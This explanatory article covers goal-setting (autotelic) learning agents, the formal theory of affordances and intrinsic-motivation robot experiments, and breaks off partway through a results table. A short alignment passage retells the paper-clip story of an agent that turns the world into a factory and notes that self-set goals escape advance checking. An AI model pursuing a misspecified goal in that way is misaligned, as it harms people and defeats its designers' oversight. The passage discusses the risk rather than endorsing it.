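# How learning agents can find their own goals: affordance learning and intrinsic motivation

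## What it means for an agent to set its own goals

People who build learning machines usually decide in advance what the machine should achieve, such as winning at chess or moving a parcel in a warehouse, and training strengthens whatever behaviour achieves it. A smaller line of research studies machines that have to work out for themselves which outcomes are worth learning to produce. It grew out of developmental robotics, which builds robots to model how children learn, and has since merged with reinforcement learning, the main technical framework for training machines to act. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of this work, calls such machines autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

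### Reinforcement learning at a table

The example throughout is a robot arm at a table that holds a button, a drawer, three blocks and a ball. The ball rolls about at random, whatever the arm does.

In reinforcement learning, the arm and its program are the agent, and everything else is its environment. The state describes the situation at a given moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, the positions of the blocks, and whether the drawer is open. The agent picks an action, such as a small turn of one motor. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

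Designers usually make later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent tries to increase r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, and this small difference is enough to favour the quicker route.

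Formally, the problem has five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition rule that gives the chances of each next state, a distribution of starting states, and the reward function. The first four describe the agent and its world. Only the reward function specifies what somebody wants, and Murphy says plainly that the method relies on the user for this part. Chess shows how much a designer settles before any learning begins. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes how the designer picks the reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) and decides what a state contains, including where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and whether the king or rook has already moved, which affects whether castling is legal.

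A robot arm trained with one reward function learns only one behaviour. To get several behaviours from the same arm, researchers use a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as input alongside the state. With the blocks in the same places, the goal "drawer open" should produce one set of movements and "button pressed" another. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the state matches the current goal and 0 otherwise. The agent still doesn't choose its own goals, because in the standard form of the problem engineers write both the set of goals and the reward for each.

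### What counts as a goal

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description of an outcome paired with a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has reached it. We will call this function the achievement test. If the goal is to move the red block to a certain spot, the description is the spot's coordinates, z. The test extracts the block's position from the state, measures its distance from z, and returns 1 if the distance is below a small threshold and 0 if it isn't. The description can also be a sentence, such as "the red block is in the drawer", and then the test is a classifier that takes the state as input and returns yes or no.

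The test matters at least as much as the description, because the arm trains against the test. If the test for "drawer open" only checks whether the gripper is touching the handle, the arm will learn to touch the handle.

This definition leaves out much behavior that looks self-directed. An agent rewarded for meeting anything surprising (one of several curiosity rewards) can explore the table thoroughly, but it holds no description of an outcome, and its policy takes no goal as input. Colas and colleagues exclude such agents from their survey because a reward for surprise doesn't represent a goal in the sense they borrow from psychology, which is something in the future that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding.

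An autotelic agent represents, generates, selects and pursues its own goals. Besides the policy, it could learn how to describe goals, which descriptions are valid (the goal space), which goal to practise now, and how to test for success. In practice, Colas and colleagues apply the term more loosely, to any architecture that selects its own goals. In the simplest of these, the designers supply the goal descriptions, the goal space and the success test.

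Their treatment of Agent57, a program that learns to play video games, shows how loose the term "autotelic" is. At the start of each episode, Agent57 picks a weight for mixing the game's own reward with a curiosity reward. Its makers don't mention goals. But if we call the weight a goal and count the picking mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic with no change to its code. Calling an agent autotelic therefore tells us rather little about it, and it's more useful to ask which of the four parts the designer wrote.

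In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) use "autotelic" more strictly, only for agents whose goal generation is fully internal. They call an agent "teachable" if other agents can influence its internal goal generation, for example through demonstrations or instructions. They note that even under the stricter definition, an autonomous agent may keep sampling the same limited set of goals forever.

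### Three senses of "not defined in the environment"

Researchers often describe self-set goals as goals that the environment doesn't define. That phrase covers three claims, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest condition is that the goal is *unrewarded*, meaning the agent gets no outside reward for reaching it. Formally, this means deleting the reward function from the problem and keeping the other four parts, as Colas and colleagues do. Any reward the arm receives must then come from its own program. But an arm could meet this condition by picking at random from four goals that an engineer typed in. An experimenter can easily test such a weak condition by withholding outside reward, letting the arm run, and seeing what it can do afterwards.

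A goal is *unlisted* if it is not on any list the designer wrote. A list can be a general description instead of separate items. If a designer defines a goal as any position of the red block within the arm's reach, that description covers infinitely many goals, and an arm that picks one is still choosing from the designer's list. Most of the systems in the survey by Colas and colleagues work this way. In one large example, goals are logical combinations of predefined relations such as being near, seeing or holding something. The number of combinations is huge, but the designers fixed the relations and the rules for combining them.

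Some systems go further by training a model on the images the agent has seen and drawing new target images from it. Nobody writes these goals down, but they stay within the range of what the agent has already seen. A program called IMAGINE recombines words from earlier goals to describe outcomes it has never encountered.

To show that a goal is unlisted, one has to compare the goals the agent pursued with the designer's goal space. Counting distinct goals is not enough. Sigaud and colleagues give the example of an agent that aims at higher and higher speeds, getting ever closer to its maximum. It never runs out of new goals, but only a naive observer would call that open-ended learning. On their account, novelty is always relative to an observer, so someone has to say what would count as new before evidence can show whether a goal is new.

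The strongest claim is that the goal was *inexpressible* in the representation the designer supplied. Suppose the arm's state contains only its joint angles and the coordinates of the blocks. No selection or recombination of these will yield the goal "drawer open". Goals that depend on the past raise a similar problem. If the achievement test sees only the present state, and the state keeps no record of the past, the arm can't have the goal of pressing the button twice. According to Colas and colleagues, engineers usually fix this by adding a feature to the state that captures the missing history.

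Amir and colleagues explain that what a state should contain depends on the goal. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent what kind of vehicle is coming and whether it is free. An agent that adopted a really new kind of goal would therefore also have to change how it represents the world. Sigaud and colleagues formally distinguish first-order problems, in which all goals come from one goal space, from second-order problems, in which one process keeps producing new goal spaces and another produces goals within each. They add that the new spaces might be trivial variations, so the second-order form doesn't guarantee anything interesting.

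Some goals may also be impossible to capture with a standard reward function, whatever the state contains. The opposite view, the "reward hypothesis", is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Amir and colleagues cite recent theoretical work against it, and define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over whole sequences of actions and observations. Murphy leaves the question open, arguing that the answer depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". That seems right, and it is a reason to specify the representation and kind of reward before calling a goal inexpressible.

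If the arm has a camera, every visible outcome is in one sense already in the pixels. If it learns from its images to tell an open drawer from a shut one, "drawer open" is new relative to a list of block coordinates but not relative to the camera images. An arm without a microphone can't make the click of the button a goal. A fair test would be to find two situations that the original representation described identically and that the agent's later goals tell apart. This is much more demanding than showing that an arm can learn without outside reward, which is no evidence that it would pass this test.

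### Goals that already belong to someone

Two other abilities are easy to confuse with setting a goal. The first is inferring someone else's goal. Suppose a person sits at the table and keeps putting the red block in the drawer, and the arm works out what the person wants and starts to help. Nobody typed in this goal, but the arm didn't set it either, because the person already had it.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods make this kind of inference by estimating the reward function behind observed behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a hard version, where the person is still finding out what they like, as when someone samples several film genres before settling on thrillers. They assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then predict the best choice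 well by naming whatever the person chose last. Estimating how much the person values each option is harder, because someone who always chooses thrillers shows that they like thrillers most, but not by how much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any estimation method, there is some person for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time.

Inferring another agent's goal differs from setting one's own because inference has a right answer, even if the observer can never fully recover it. A goal that the arm sets for itself can be judged on whether it is reachable, useful, or acceptable to the people nearby, but not on whether it is correct, because there is no existing goal for it to match.

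The other ability is breaking up an assigned task. An arm told to put the red block in the drawer may find that it has to open the drawer first. Hierarchical reinforcement learning studies how agents discover such steps. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field at length. Its usual unit is the option, which consists of a policy, a rule for where it may start and a rule for when it stops. An option often has its own reward, internal to the agent and separate from the environment's, for reaching a subgoal that is easier than the whole task. One early method looks for states that many successful attempts share, and in this example it would soon pick out the open drawer.

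All of that happens inside the agent and can look much like goal-setting, but Colas and colleagues leave these methods out of the autotelic family because the top-level goal comes from outside. Without the instruction about the red block, "successful attempt" has no meaning, so the method has no basis for its search. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, though, because Klissarov and colleagues also cover ways of finding options that aim at varied behaviour or better exploration, and some of those need no assigned task. The two kinds of method often use the same machinery, but they differ in whether the subgoal serves a task a person assigned.

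### What the designers still supply

Every system in this literature starts with things people chose for it. They chose the arm's body, the motor commands that count as actions, and the sensors that feed the state. Together with the situation on the table, these determine the arm's affordances, the things this particular arm can do there. A two-fingered gripper, for example, can hold a block but can't pour water. People also supplied a source of preference among outcomes. This may be an internal reward, for example one for getting better at things, or a language model pretrained on human writing that suggests what to try. Either one makes the arm more likely to pursue some goals than others, even before it has moved.

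The idea of a self-set goal is still meaningful. Children don't choose their bodies either, and Sigaud and colleagues report the view that evolution gave organisms curiosity just as it gave them hunger. On a modest reading, the agent's particular goals come from its own history, within limits that someone else set. The ball on the table shows why those limits aren't enough to guide learning. The agent can express the goal "ball at the left edge", and the test for it will sometimes return yes, but if the arm can't influence the ball, practice won't make the goal come true more often.

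The question also matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A familiar worry is a badly written reward. Murphy retells Nick Bostrom's story of an agent, rewarded for making paper clips, that turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. Somebody could have read and corrected that reward, but when an agent chooses its own goals, its designers have no list of them to check in advance. For a robot arm moving blocks on a table, the likely problem is wasted effort, which is the concern of *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025). The arm might spend a week learning to spin a block when its owner wanted the blocks put away. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) separate the purposes people have for a robot from the robot's internal representations of them, which they call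 desires, and from the specific goals it pursues in a given setting. They call getting the desires to match the purposes the purpose-desire alignment problem. A mismatch could do much more harm in an agent that can do more than push blocks around.

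## Working out what an agent can do: the formal theory of affordances

A robot arm that picks goals freely will waste practice on some of them, such as goals for the randomly rolling ball. Its builder would therefore like it to work out early what it can and can't bring about. The theory for this step uses the term "affordance", which comes from psychology.

The American psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. Machine-learning researchers usually date the idea to 1977. An affordance depends on the animal's body as well as on the object. A flat, rigid surface at knee height is a seat, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. Similarly, a hand that can grasp a five-inch cube can't grasp a ten-inch one. An affordance doesn't depend on what the animal currently wants. In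 Gibson's view, a postbox affords posting letters even to someone who has no letter to send. People can get affordances wrong, as when they walk into a closed glass door.

### Intents and affordances

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turned this idea into a definition that a reinforcement learning agent can use. Like Gibson, they separate what is possible from what is desirable. A coffee machine affords making coffee even late at night, when drinking it would be a bad idea. They therefore leave reward out of the definition and judge whether an action has succeeded by its intent, the result it is meant to have.

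Because actions don't always work, an intent is a probability distribution over next states. For an action a in a state s, the intent I_a(s) gives the probability that each possible next state s′ should have, and P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability it actually has. The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities over all possible next states. The action satisfies the intent to degree ε in that state if this distance is at most ε. The affordance is the set of all state-action pairs that meet this condition.

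Suppose the action is a pull on the drawer handle, and the intent is that the drawer ends up open for certain. If the pull works nine times in ten, the probabilities differ by 0.1 for "open" and by 0.1 for "shut", so the distance is 0.1. With ε set at 0.2, pulling counts as an affordance whenever the gripper is on the handle, but with ε at 0.05 it doesn't. If ε is 1, every action counts as an affordance, and if ε is very small, the agent may have no affordances at all.

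The test handles the ball correctly if the intent is "ball at the left edge". If a push leaves the ball there one time in ten, the distance is 0.9 and the push fails the test. But the definition compares the result only with the intent, not with what would have happened anyway. If the intent is "the ball has moved", every action passes, including doing nothing. The affordances therefore reflect the arm's own influence only if someone chooses the intents carefully.

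### Faster planning and easier model learning

Khetarpal and colleagues claim two benefits for this definition. One is faster planning, because the agent has fewer actions to compare before it acts. They timed a standard planning method on simulated grids 7 to 25 squares wide, where each action failed half the time. Affordances made planning much faster, especially on grids more than 15 squares wide.

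The other benefit is that the agent can learn a simpler world model. A partial world model predicts the results of some state-action pairs and ignores the rest. To test this, Khetarpal and colleagues had a simulated agent move around a box with a wall across the middle. They gave it four intents (moving left, right, up and down) and a function that checked which of these each move fulfilled. From these results, the agent learned a classifier that predicts whether a move will fulfil at least one intent. It then learned an ordinary model from all its moves, and a partial model from only the moves that the classifier predicted would fulfil an intent.

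The two kinds of model had similar training errors but behaved differently near the wall. For a move away from the wall that was longer than any in training, only one of five ordinary models gave a good prediction, while all five partial models gave reasonable ones. For an equally long move into the wall, ordinary models predicted that the agent would pass through it or slide along it. The classifier ruled that move out, so the partial model did not have to predict its result. The partial model could use a simple rule, that the new position is the old position plus the displacement, whereas the ordinary model also had to learn the exceptions.

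The price is that an agent that ignores some actions may miss the best one. Khetarpal and colleagues put a limit on the planning loss, which is the reward an agent forgoes by planning with a partial model learned from data instead of a perfect model of everything:

loss ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × [ 2γε + √( ln(2AΠ/c) / 2n ) ]

Here R is the largest reward for a single step, γ is the discount on later rewards, n is the amount of data, and c is the chance that the guarantee fails. A is the number of state-action pairs in the affordance, and Π is the number of policies that could be best when the agent considers only those pairs. The first term in the bracket grows when the intents describe real outcomes badly. The second grows with the size of the affordance and shrinks with more data. Replacing a few crude intents with many precise ones improves the description of outcomes but enlarges the affordance.

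The limit is numerically weak. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, an agent can't collect more than 100 in total, yet an ε of 0.01 puts the limit at 396. The formula is more useful as a guide to the trade-off, where it matches the experiments. On a 19-by-19 grid, with 25 to 200 recorded runs, an affordance of intermediate size gave the smallest loss. A very selective one left out useful actions, and a very permissive one made the agent estimate too much from too little data. With more data, larger affordances did better.

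A follow-up paper, *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021), suggests that affordances improve an agent's success more by helping it learn a model than by helping it plan. The paper extended the theory to options, the multi-step actions of hierarchical reinforcement learning, and tested it on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid. The task had 500 states and 75 options, which makes 37,500 state-option pairs. A hand-written affordance cut these to 4,000, and a learned one cut them to 2,000. When the taxi used the 4,000 pairs to collect data and train its model, it needed far less data to deliver passengers reliably. When it used them only for planning, with the same model as before, its success rate didn't improve, because considering fewer options saves computation but doesn't correct the model's bad predictions.

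### Affordances that hold across tasks

Each of these experiments concerns a single task. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, consider an arm that faces many related tasks, such as building a tower, sorting blocks by colour or clearing the table. Their intents cover the whole course of a multi-step action such as "pick up the red block", and they write the tolerance as ζ (zeta) instead of ε. They also add a measure of robustness, δ (delta). An affordance is δ-robust if the chance of missing the intent by ζ or more in a randomly drawn task is at most δ. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result of picking up the red block must come within 0.1 of the intent in at least 95% of tasks.

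Grasping a block that has nothing on top of it should meet this standard, because it depends only on the arm's body and what is in front of the arm. Khetarpal and colleagues call such intents task-agnostic. The arm can learn a task-agnostic affordance once and reuse it in other tasks. Placing one block inside another is task-specific, because it works only in tasks that include a hollow block of the right size.

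Another of their examples confuses what is possible with what is desirable. They call stacking the red block on the blue one task-specific, partly because stacking would be useless or wrong if the task were to put every block in a box, although the arm could still do it. The coffee machine example from 2020 kept the two separate. An agent that sets its own goals has good reason to do the same, because it needs to know which actions work even when it has no assigned task to make one more useful than another.

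### Why a competent agent must encode a partial world model

The first theorem in the 2026 paper recovers a world model from good behaviour, reversing the usual order of planning, which normally uses a world model to produce good behaviour. The method comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose an outsider wants to know how often a pull opens the drawer, but can only set the arm tasks and watch its first move. The outsider offers the arm two ways to succeed. If it starts by pressing the button, it must then pull the shut drawer 100 times and have it open at most k times. If it starts by lifting a block, it must pull the drawer 100 times and have it open more than k times. Say the pull works 70% of the time. A competent arm will press the button when k is 90 and lift the block when k is 50. As the outsider varies k, the arm's choice will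 switch at about 70, and dividing by 100 gives a probability of about 0.7. The outsider has learned this probability from the arm's choices alone, so the arm's policy must contain that information.

The estimate becomes more precise as the number of pulls grows, so the result requires agents that are good at deep tasks, which have many steps to complete in order. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't encode any world model.

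The 2026 theorem applies the method to afforded actions only, and it allows for an agent that sometimes does badly. In this theorem, ζ is the largest acceptable gap between the agent's chance of success and the best possible chance, and δ limits how often the agent exceeds that gap on a randomly drawn task. If n is the number of repetitions, such as pulls on the drawer, the characteristic error in a recovered probability is

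φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) )

With ζ = 0.1, this comes to 0.11 for 25 repetitions and 0.055 for 100. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the depth, so quadrupling the depth halves it. The agent's lapses can push the error higher, but probably not by much. With δ = 0.05 and 100 repetitions, the formula gives less than a 3% chance of an error above 0.105.

The proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, that its lapses on different tasks are independent, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption would not hold if the ball could fall off the table for good. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxed the first assumption by extending the 2025 result to agents that choose partly at random, and also extended it to environments that the agent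 sees only in part. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn how its world works, though the model an outsider can recover from it is less accurate.

The theorem shows what an agent's policy must contain if the agent is already good at long tasks, but it does not provide a method for building such an agent. Richens and colleagues add that a model encoded in a policy is not evidence that the agent plans with it.

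### Searching with a short list of actions

Affordances are useful in practice because they can shorten the search for a sequence of actions that works. Suppose a task takes five actions in the right order, a robot arm has 20 actions to choose from at each step, and only one sequence works. If the arm guesses whole sequences at random, it will need 20⁵ tries on average, or 3.2 million. If affordances narrow the choice to 4 actions at each step, and the right action is always among them, it will need an average of 4⁵ tries, or 1,024, which is 3,125 times fewer.

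But if even one of the five actions is missing from the short list, the arm will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues protect against this by letting the arm sometimes pick one of the 16 actions that aren't on the list. How often it should do so depends on how many of the necessary actions are missing, which is unknown. They therefore draw a new probability before each attempt, from 2L + 3 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, where L is the length of the sequence. They prove in their second theorem that the arm then needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as it would with the best fixed probability, where e is about 2.72. This factor grows linearly with L, while the possible reduction in attempts is exponential in L.

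For a sequence of five actions, that factor is about 35. Putting the example into their formulas gives these average numbers of attempts:

| How the arm picks actions | All five needed actions on the short list | One needed action missing from it |
|---|---:|---:|
| From all 20 equally | 3,200,000 | 3,200,000 |
| From the short list of 4 only | 1,024 | Never succeeds |
| With the best fixed correction | 1,024 | 50,000 |
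| With the correction drawn afresh each time | about 5,250 | about 135,000 |

Not knowing the right correction increases the number of attempts by much less than 35-fold here. But if none of the five actions were on the short list, the last method would need about 5.4 million attempts, more than with no list. The safeguard can also bring back only actions that were among the original 20. These figures assume blind guessing, with no feedback until the end of a sequence. An arm that could learn from partial success would need fewer attempts.

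### The block-arrangement experiment

Khetarpal and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated table, where an arm had to move 3, 5 or 7 blocks close to each other. A pretrained language model served as the world model. Given a description of the table, an action and four worked examples, it predicted what the table would look like next. In the full-model version, the search could try any action. In the partial-model version, the language model first predicted which actions were possible, and the search tried only those. The search was limited to four simulations, each looking up to ten states ahead for a state with a reward of 10.

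The results are averages over four random seeds. The 3-block experiments also included a version in which an ordinary program supplied the correct affordances.

| Blocks | World model | Search score | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | Full | 0.0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| 3 | Partial | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| 3 | Partial, correct affordances supplied | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |
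| 5 | Full | 0.087 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| 5 | Partial | 0.224 | 2.215 | 40 | 5 |

With 3 blocks, the search never found a reward within its budget when it used the full model, and the arm never finished the task. The partial model did much better, but it saved calls to the language model only when a program supplied the affordances, because listing them with the language model also takes calls.

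A second set of measurements covers 5 and 7 blocks, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The leaf score rates the end points of the search. The predicted reward comes from running the plan inside the world model, and the last column gives the reward from running the same plan in the simulator.

| Blocks | World model | Leaf score | Predicted reward | Reward in the simulator |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
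| 5 | Full | 0.089 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 1.26 | 0.79 ± 0.25 |
| 5 | Partial | 0.235 ± 0.087 | 0.92 ± 0.71 | 1.56 ± 0.45 |
| 7 | Full | −0.011 ± 0.057 | −0.19 ± 0.51 | −0.84 ± 0.11 |
| 7 | Partial | 0.018 ± 0.12 | 0.39 ± 0.57 | 0.21 ± 0.62 |

The partial model does better in every row, but with only four seeds the evidence is much stronger for 5 blocks than for 7. At 7 blocks the leaf scores are too close to tell apart, and the reward in the simulator varied a lot from seed to seed. Some of the advantage may also come from hand-written rules in the prompt for listing actions, such as that a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it.

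In a separate test with 3 blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the search a perfect world model, the simulator itself, and varied only how accurate the affordances were. The search performed better with more accurate affordances. Badly wrong ones can keep the search from ever considering the right action, even with a perfect model, and they led to what the researchers call "catastrophic failures", particularly when the search budget was small.

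### Where the intents come from

In all this work, the intents come first and the affordances follow from them. The 2020 paper lists this as a limitation and suggests that agents might learn intents from data. The 2021 paper assumes that the intents and options are fixed in advance. In the 2026 work, the intents are four English sentences in a prompt, one about which blocks can move and three about where a block can go. Khetarpal and colleagues call for something better than prompt engineering.

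Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code of Action*, used a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to propose intents for simple web-page tasks and to write programs that pick out the afforded clicks and drags. Each page had 4,096 possible actions. Across 23 tasks, an agent restricted to the afforded ones learned more than ten times as efficiently early in training. Cherif and colleagues note that the method fails if the programs leave out necessary actions, but if they include useless ones, the agent does no worse than an ordinary learner.

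They also distinguish an intent, such as "click on a tab", from a goal, such as "click on Tab 1". The model generated its intents from a task description and sample instructions, so people still supplied the goals.

This is a serious gap for an agent that is supposed to find its own goals, because an intent with a function that checks whether it has been achieved is already very close to a goal with an achievement test. An agent can use the theory to remove candidate goals that it can't achieve with its arm, which would save a lot of wasted practice, but the theory gives it no way to add "drawer open" to a list that mentions only blocks. Robots that learn affordances by exploring try to do without the list, while some critics doubt that any formal definition can capture affordances.

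Even as a filter, the theory can be too strict for an agent that is still learning. The result of a multi-step action depends on the arm's current skill. An arm that opens the drawer one time in three will fail the test for "drawer open", just as it fails the test for "ball at the left edge". Practice could fix only the first failure, but the arm can't tell that from a single success rate. It has to keep trying and see whether the rate improves.

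## Discovering affordances through the agent's own exploration

The formal theory of affordances starts from a list of intents, but developmental roboticists usually work in the opposite order. Their robot acts on objects without a specific goal, records what changes, and then sorts the changes into kinds. The designer doesn't have to list "drawer open" as an intent, because a robot arm that pulls on enough things will eventually pull on the drawer's handle.

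### From random actions to kinds of effect

Each trial leaves a record of the object, the action and the effect. Suppose the arm pushes everything on the table many times. The blocks slide a little and stop, the button goes down and springs back, and the shut drawer doesn't move. Grouping similar records gives three kinds of effect that nobody named beforehand. The arm can then learn to predict which kind will follow from how an object looks and how the arm moves. Baldassarre, Lord and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Embodied Agent Learning Affordances With Intrinsic Motivations and Solving Extrinsic Tasks* that any two parts of the record can predict the third. An agent can use the object and action to predict the effect, which helps with planning, or use the object and the effect it wants to choose an action, which is what it needs to do once it has a goal.

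In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*, Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026) built a recent version of the whole loop. A simulated arm made 1,000 random pushes and pick-and-place movements with each of five objects: a ball, a cube and a long block in three orientations. Throughout each movement, it recorded the object's position, the force on its wrist and the contact inside its gripper. A neural network then compressed the picture of the object into three binary digits and the movement into five, and predicted the whole course of the effect from those eight digits. Because it has so few digits, the network has to give the same code to things that behave alike.

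The arm used these codes to plan up to four movements ahead. It left objects an average of 4.5 to 5.8 cm from their targets, compared with 5.1 to 8.0 cm for Diffusion Policy, a standard method that learns directly from recorded movements. In a stacking task, the arm succeeded 40% to 70% of the time, compared with 17% to 38% for Diffusion Policy.

Kilic and colleagues' experiment with a ring-shaped object shows why it is better to categorize objects by how they respond to actions than by how they look. The part of the network that processes images represented the ring as similar to the ball. But the ring doesn't roll freely when pushed, and after only three random trials, the matching method, which compares effects, grouped it with the cube. Plans based on the effects worked better than plans based on the picture. The agent discovered the categories, but the designers had scripted both the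 push and the pick-and-place, and the arm varied only details such as direction, lifting height and grip.

### Rewarding the robot for finding out

Five thousand random trials are cheap in simulation and expensive on a real arm, so researchers look for an internal reward that steers the robot towards trials it can learn from. An early example is Hart (2009), in *An Intrinsic Reward for Affordance Exploration*. Hart's robot, Dexter, had two arms and could already follow a coloured patch with its cameras and reach out to touch it. What it had to learn was when these behaviours work. For each one, Dexter kept a statistical model of the scene on the occasions when the behaviour succeeded, covering the position, speed and size of the coloured patch. Its reward for an action was

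reward = |change in the model's variance| − 0.05

The variance measures how widely the successful cases are spread. The first few successes change the estimate a lot, but later ones hardly change it, and eventually the penalty for an action exceeds its reward. Dexter could also do nothing, which carried no penalty.

In one test, Dexter could touch three balls whose positions changed after every action. The red ball moved least and the blue ball most. Dexter's model settled after about 7 actions on the red ball, 20 on the yellow and 27 on the blue, so the robot spent more actions on the more variable balls but didn't get stuck on them. In another test, the robot stopped exploring a red ball, explored a new blue one, and went back to the red one when somebody moved it 25 cm.

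These are averages over 25 trials, only one of which took place on the real robot. The other 24 ran in a simulator that drew on the models from the real trial, so they are better evidence that the reward behaves as designed than that it works on real objects. Hart also chose the behaviours, colours and measured features in advance, so Dexter discovered the conditions for success but no new outcome. Dexter updated a model only after a success, so a failed reach left it worse off and it did not learn where reaching fails.

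Baldassarre and colleagues tested whether free exploration helps an agent with later tasks. Their simulated agent looks at flat coloured shapes through a movable camera and has four ready-made actions, which move a shape or turn it green, red or blue. Each action has its own goal, and fixed thresholds determine how much a shape must change for the agent to register an effect. In the first phase, the agent explores freely and learns the probability that each action works on each shape. In the second, it sees a picture of a target arrangement and has to recreate it.

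They compared three ways of choosing what to explore. Two of them favour whatever the agent is most uncertain about, using the entropy of its estimated probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Following it works well if an action either always or never succeeds on a given shape. But in one test world, red shapes moved only 60% of the time. An agent that has learned this probability exactly still has an entropy of 0.97, so it keeps returning to the red shapes even though it has nothing left to learn about them. The third version follows learning progress, or how much its estimates have been improving, so it moves on. It learned the most accurate probabilities in that world.

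When all nine shapes were present from the start and every action was reliable, the choice hardly mattered, and all three versions completed at least 80% of the later tasks. It mattered much more when three rectangles that couldn't move appeared partway through exploration. In that case, the version following learning progress succeeded 60% of the time on the hardest task, which had five shapes to arrange, while the other two succeeded 10% and 0% of the time. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that a fully autonomous agent would have to learn the actions and goals as well.

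### Turning a recorded effect into a goal

A recorded effect contains most of what an agent needs to define a goal. If the arm's sensors once registered that the drawer front had moved 12 cm outwards, the arm can use that position as the target outcome and compare it with the current reading to test whether it has achieved the goal. It only has to store the effect and deliberately try to produce it again. Roboticists call this kind of practice goal babbling.

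*Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (Manoury, Nguyen and Buche, 2019) describes the use of intrinsic motivation on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a closed room with nine cylinders. The robot could push the green cylinders, but the red ones were fixed. It started with a way to power each wheel, a list of the objects, an obstacle sensor, and a method for reading each object's position, shape, size and colour. It had no ready-made actions such as "push", no external reward, and no known affordances.

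In each episode the robot either tries something at random or picks a goal from the effects it has learned to produce, preferring those where it is making progress. Afterwards it lists the properties that changed. If an existing affordance model accounts for a change, the robot adds the new data to that model. If not, it tries giving the model more information about the situation, and if that fails, it may create a new affordance. Each affordance also has a classifier that predicts which objects it applies to.

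Once the robot has learned to control a property, it can use that property to control something else. The robot learned to move itself after about 25 steps. It first bumped into a cylinder after about 500 steps, and between steps 600 and 800 it formed an affordance for pushing. It correctly learned that pushing depends on a cylinder's radius and height, and its classifier picked out all the green cylinders. It then learned to push one cylinder with another. Both random trials and self-set goals contributed. With random trials alone, the robot took longer to master pushing, and with goals alone, it discovered far fewer affordances.

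After 4,000 steps, most runs ended with 12 affordances, three of which Manoury and colleagues had expected. They describe the other nine as valid but unintended, the product of "unexpected correlations" between measured properties. Those nine are the most interesting result for anyone who wants robots to find goals that nobody listed, but they analyze only the three expected ones, so it is hard to tell how many of the nine would make useful goals. The designers had also given the robot a way to measure all the properties that the nine involve, so it could already represent these affordances even though nobody had listed them.

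The robot learned faster than standard reinforcement learning methods. It learned to push within 1,000 steps, while the others needed at least 12,500 steps and a reward for moving in the right direction. The only other method that learned to push one cylinder with another was CURIOUS, which also picks its own goals. CURIOUS needed 32,000 steps to reach a level that Manoury's robot reached in 2,100. Planning probably explains much of the gap, because the other methods don't plan, and Manoury and colleagues give planning as the main reason for their robot's advantage at simply moving around.

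### Starting from earlier experience

A robot that has opened many drawers shouldn't have to learn from scratch that a new one opens. In *What Can I Do Here? Learning New Skills by Imagining Visual Affordances*, Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues (2021) gave a real robot arm about 1,000 recordings of earlier robot episodes, which included opening drawers, putting lids on pots and moving toys. Their method, Visuomotor Affordance Learning, uses these recordings to train a model that takes a picture of a scene and generates possible later states of it. For example, given a picture of a shut drawer, the model can generate a picture of the drawer open.

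In a new scene, the robot draws one of these imagined outcomes and tries to reach it. The attempt counts as a success if compressed versions of the goal image and the camera image are close enough. The robot then updates its policy and draws another goal. Khazatsky and colleagues tested the robot arm on objects it had never seen, before and after ten practice attempts, which took less than five minutes.

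| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pick up a shoe | 12.5% | 50% |
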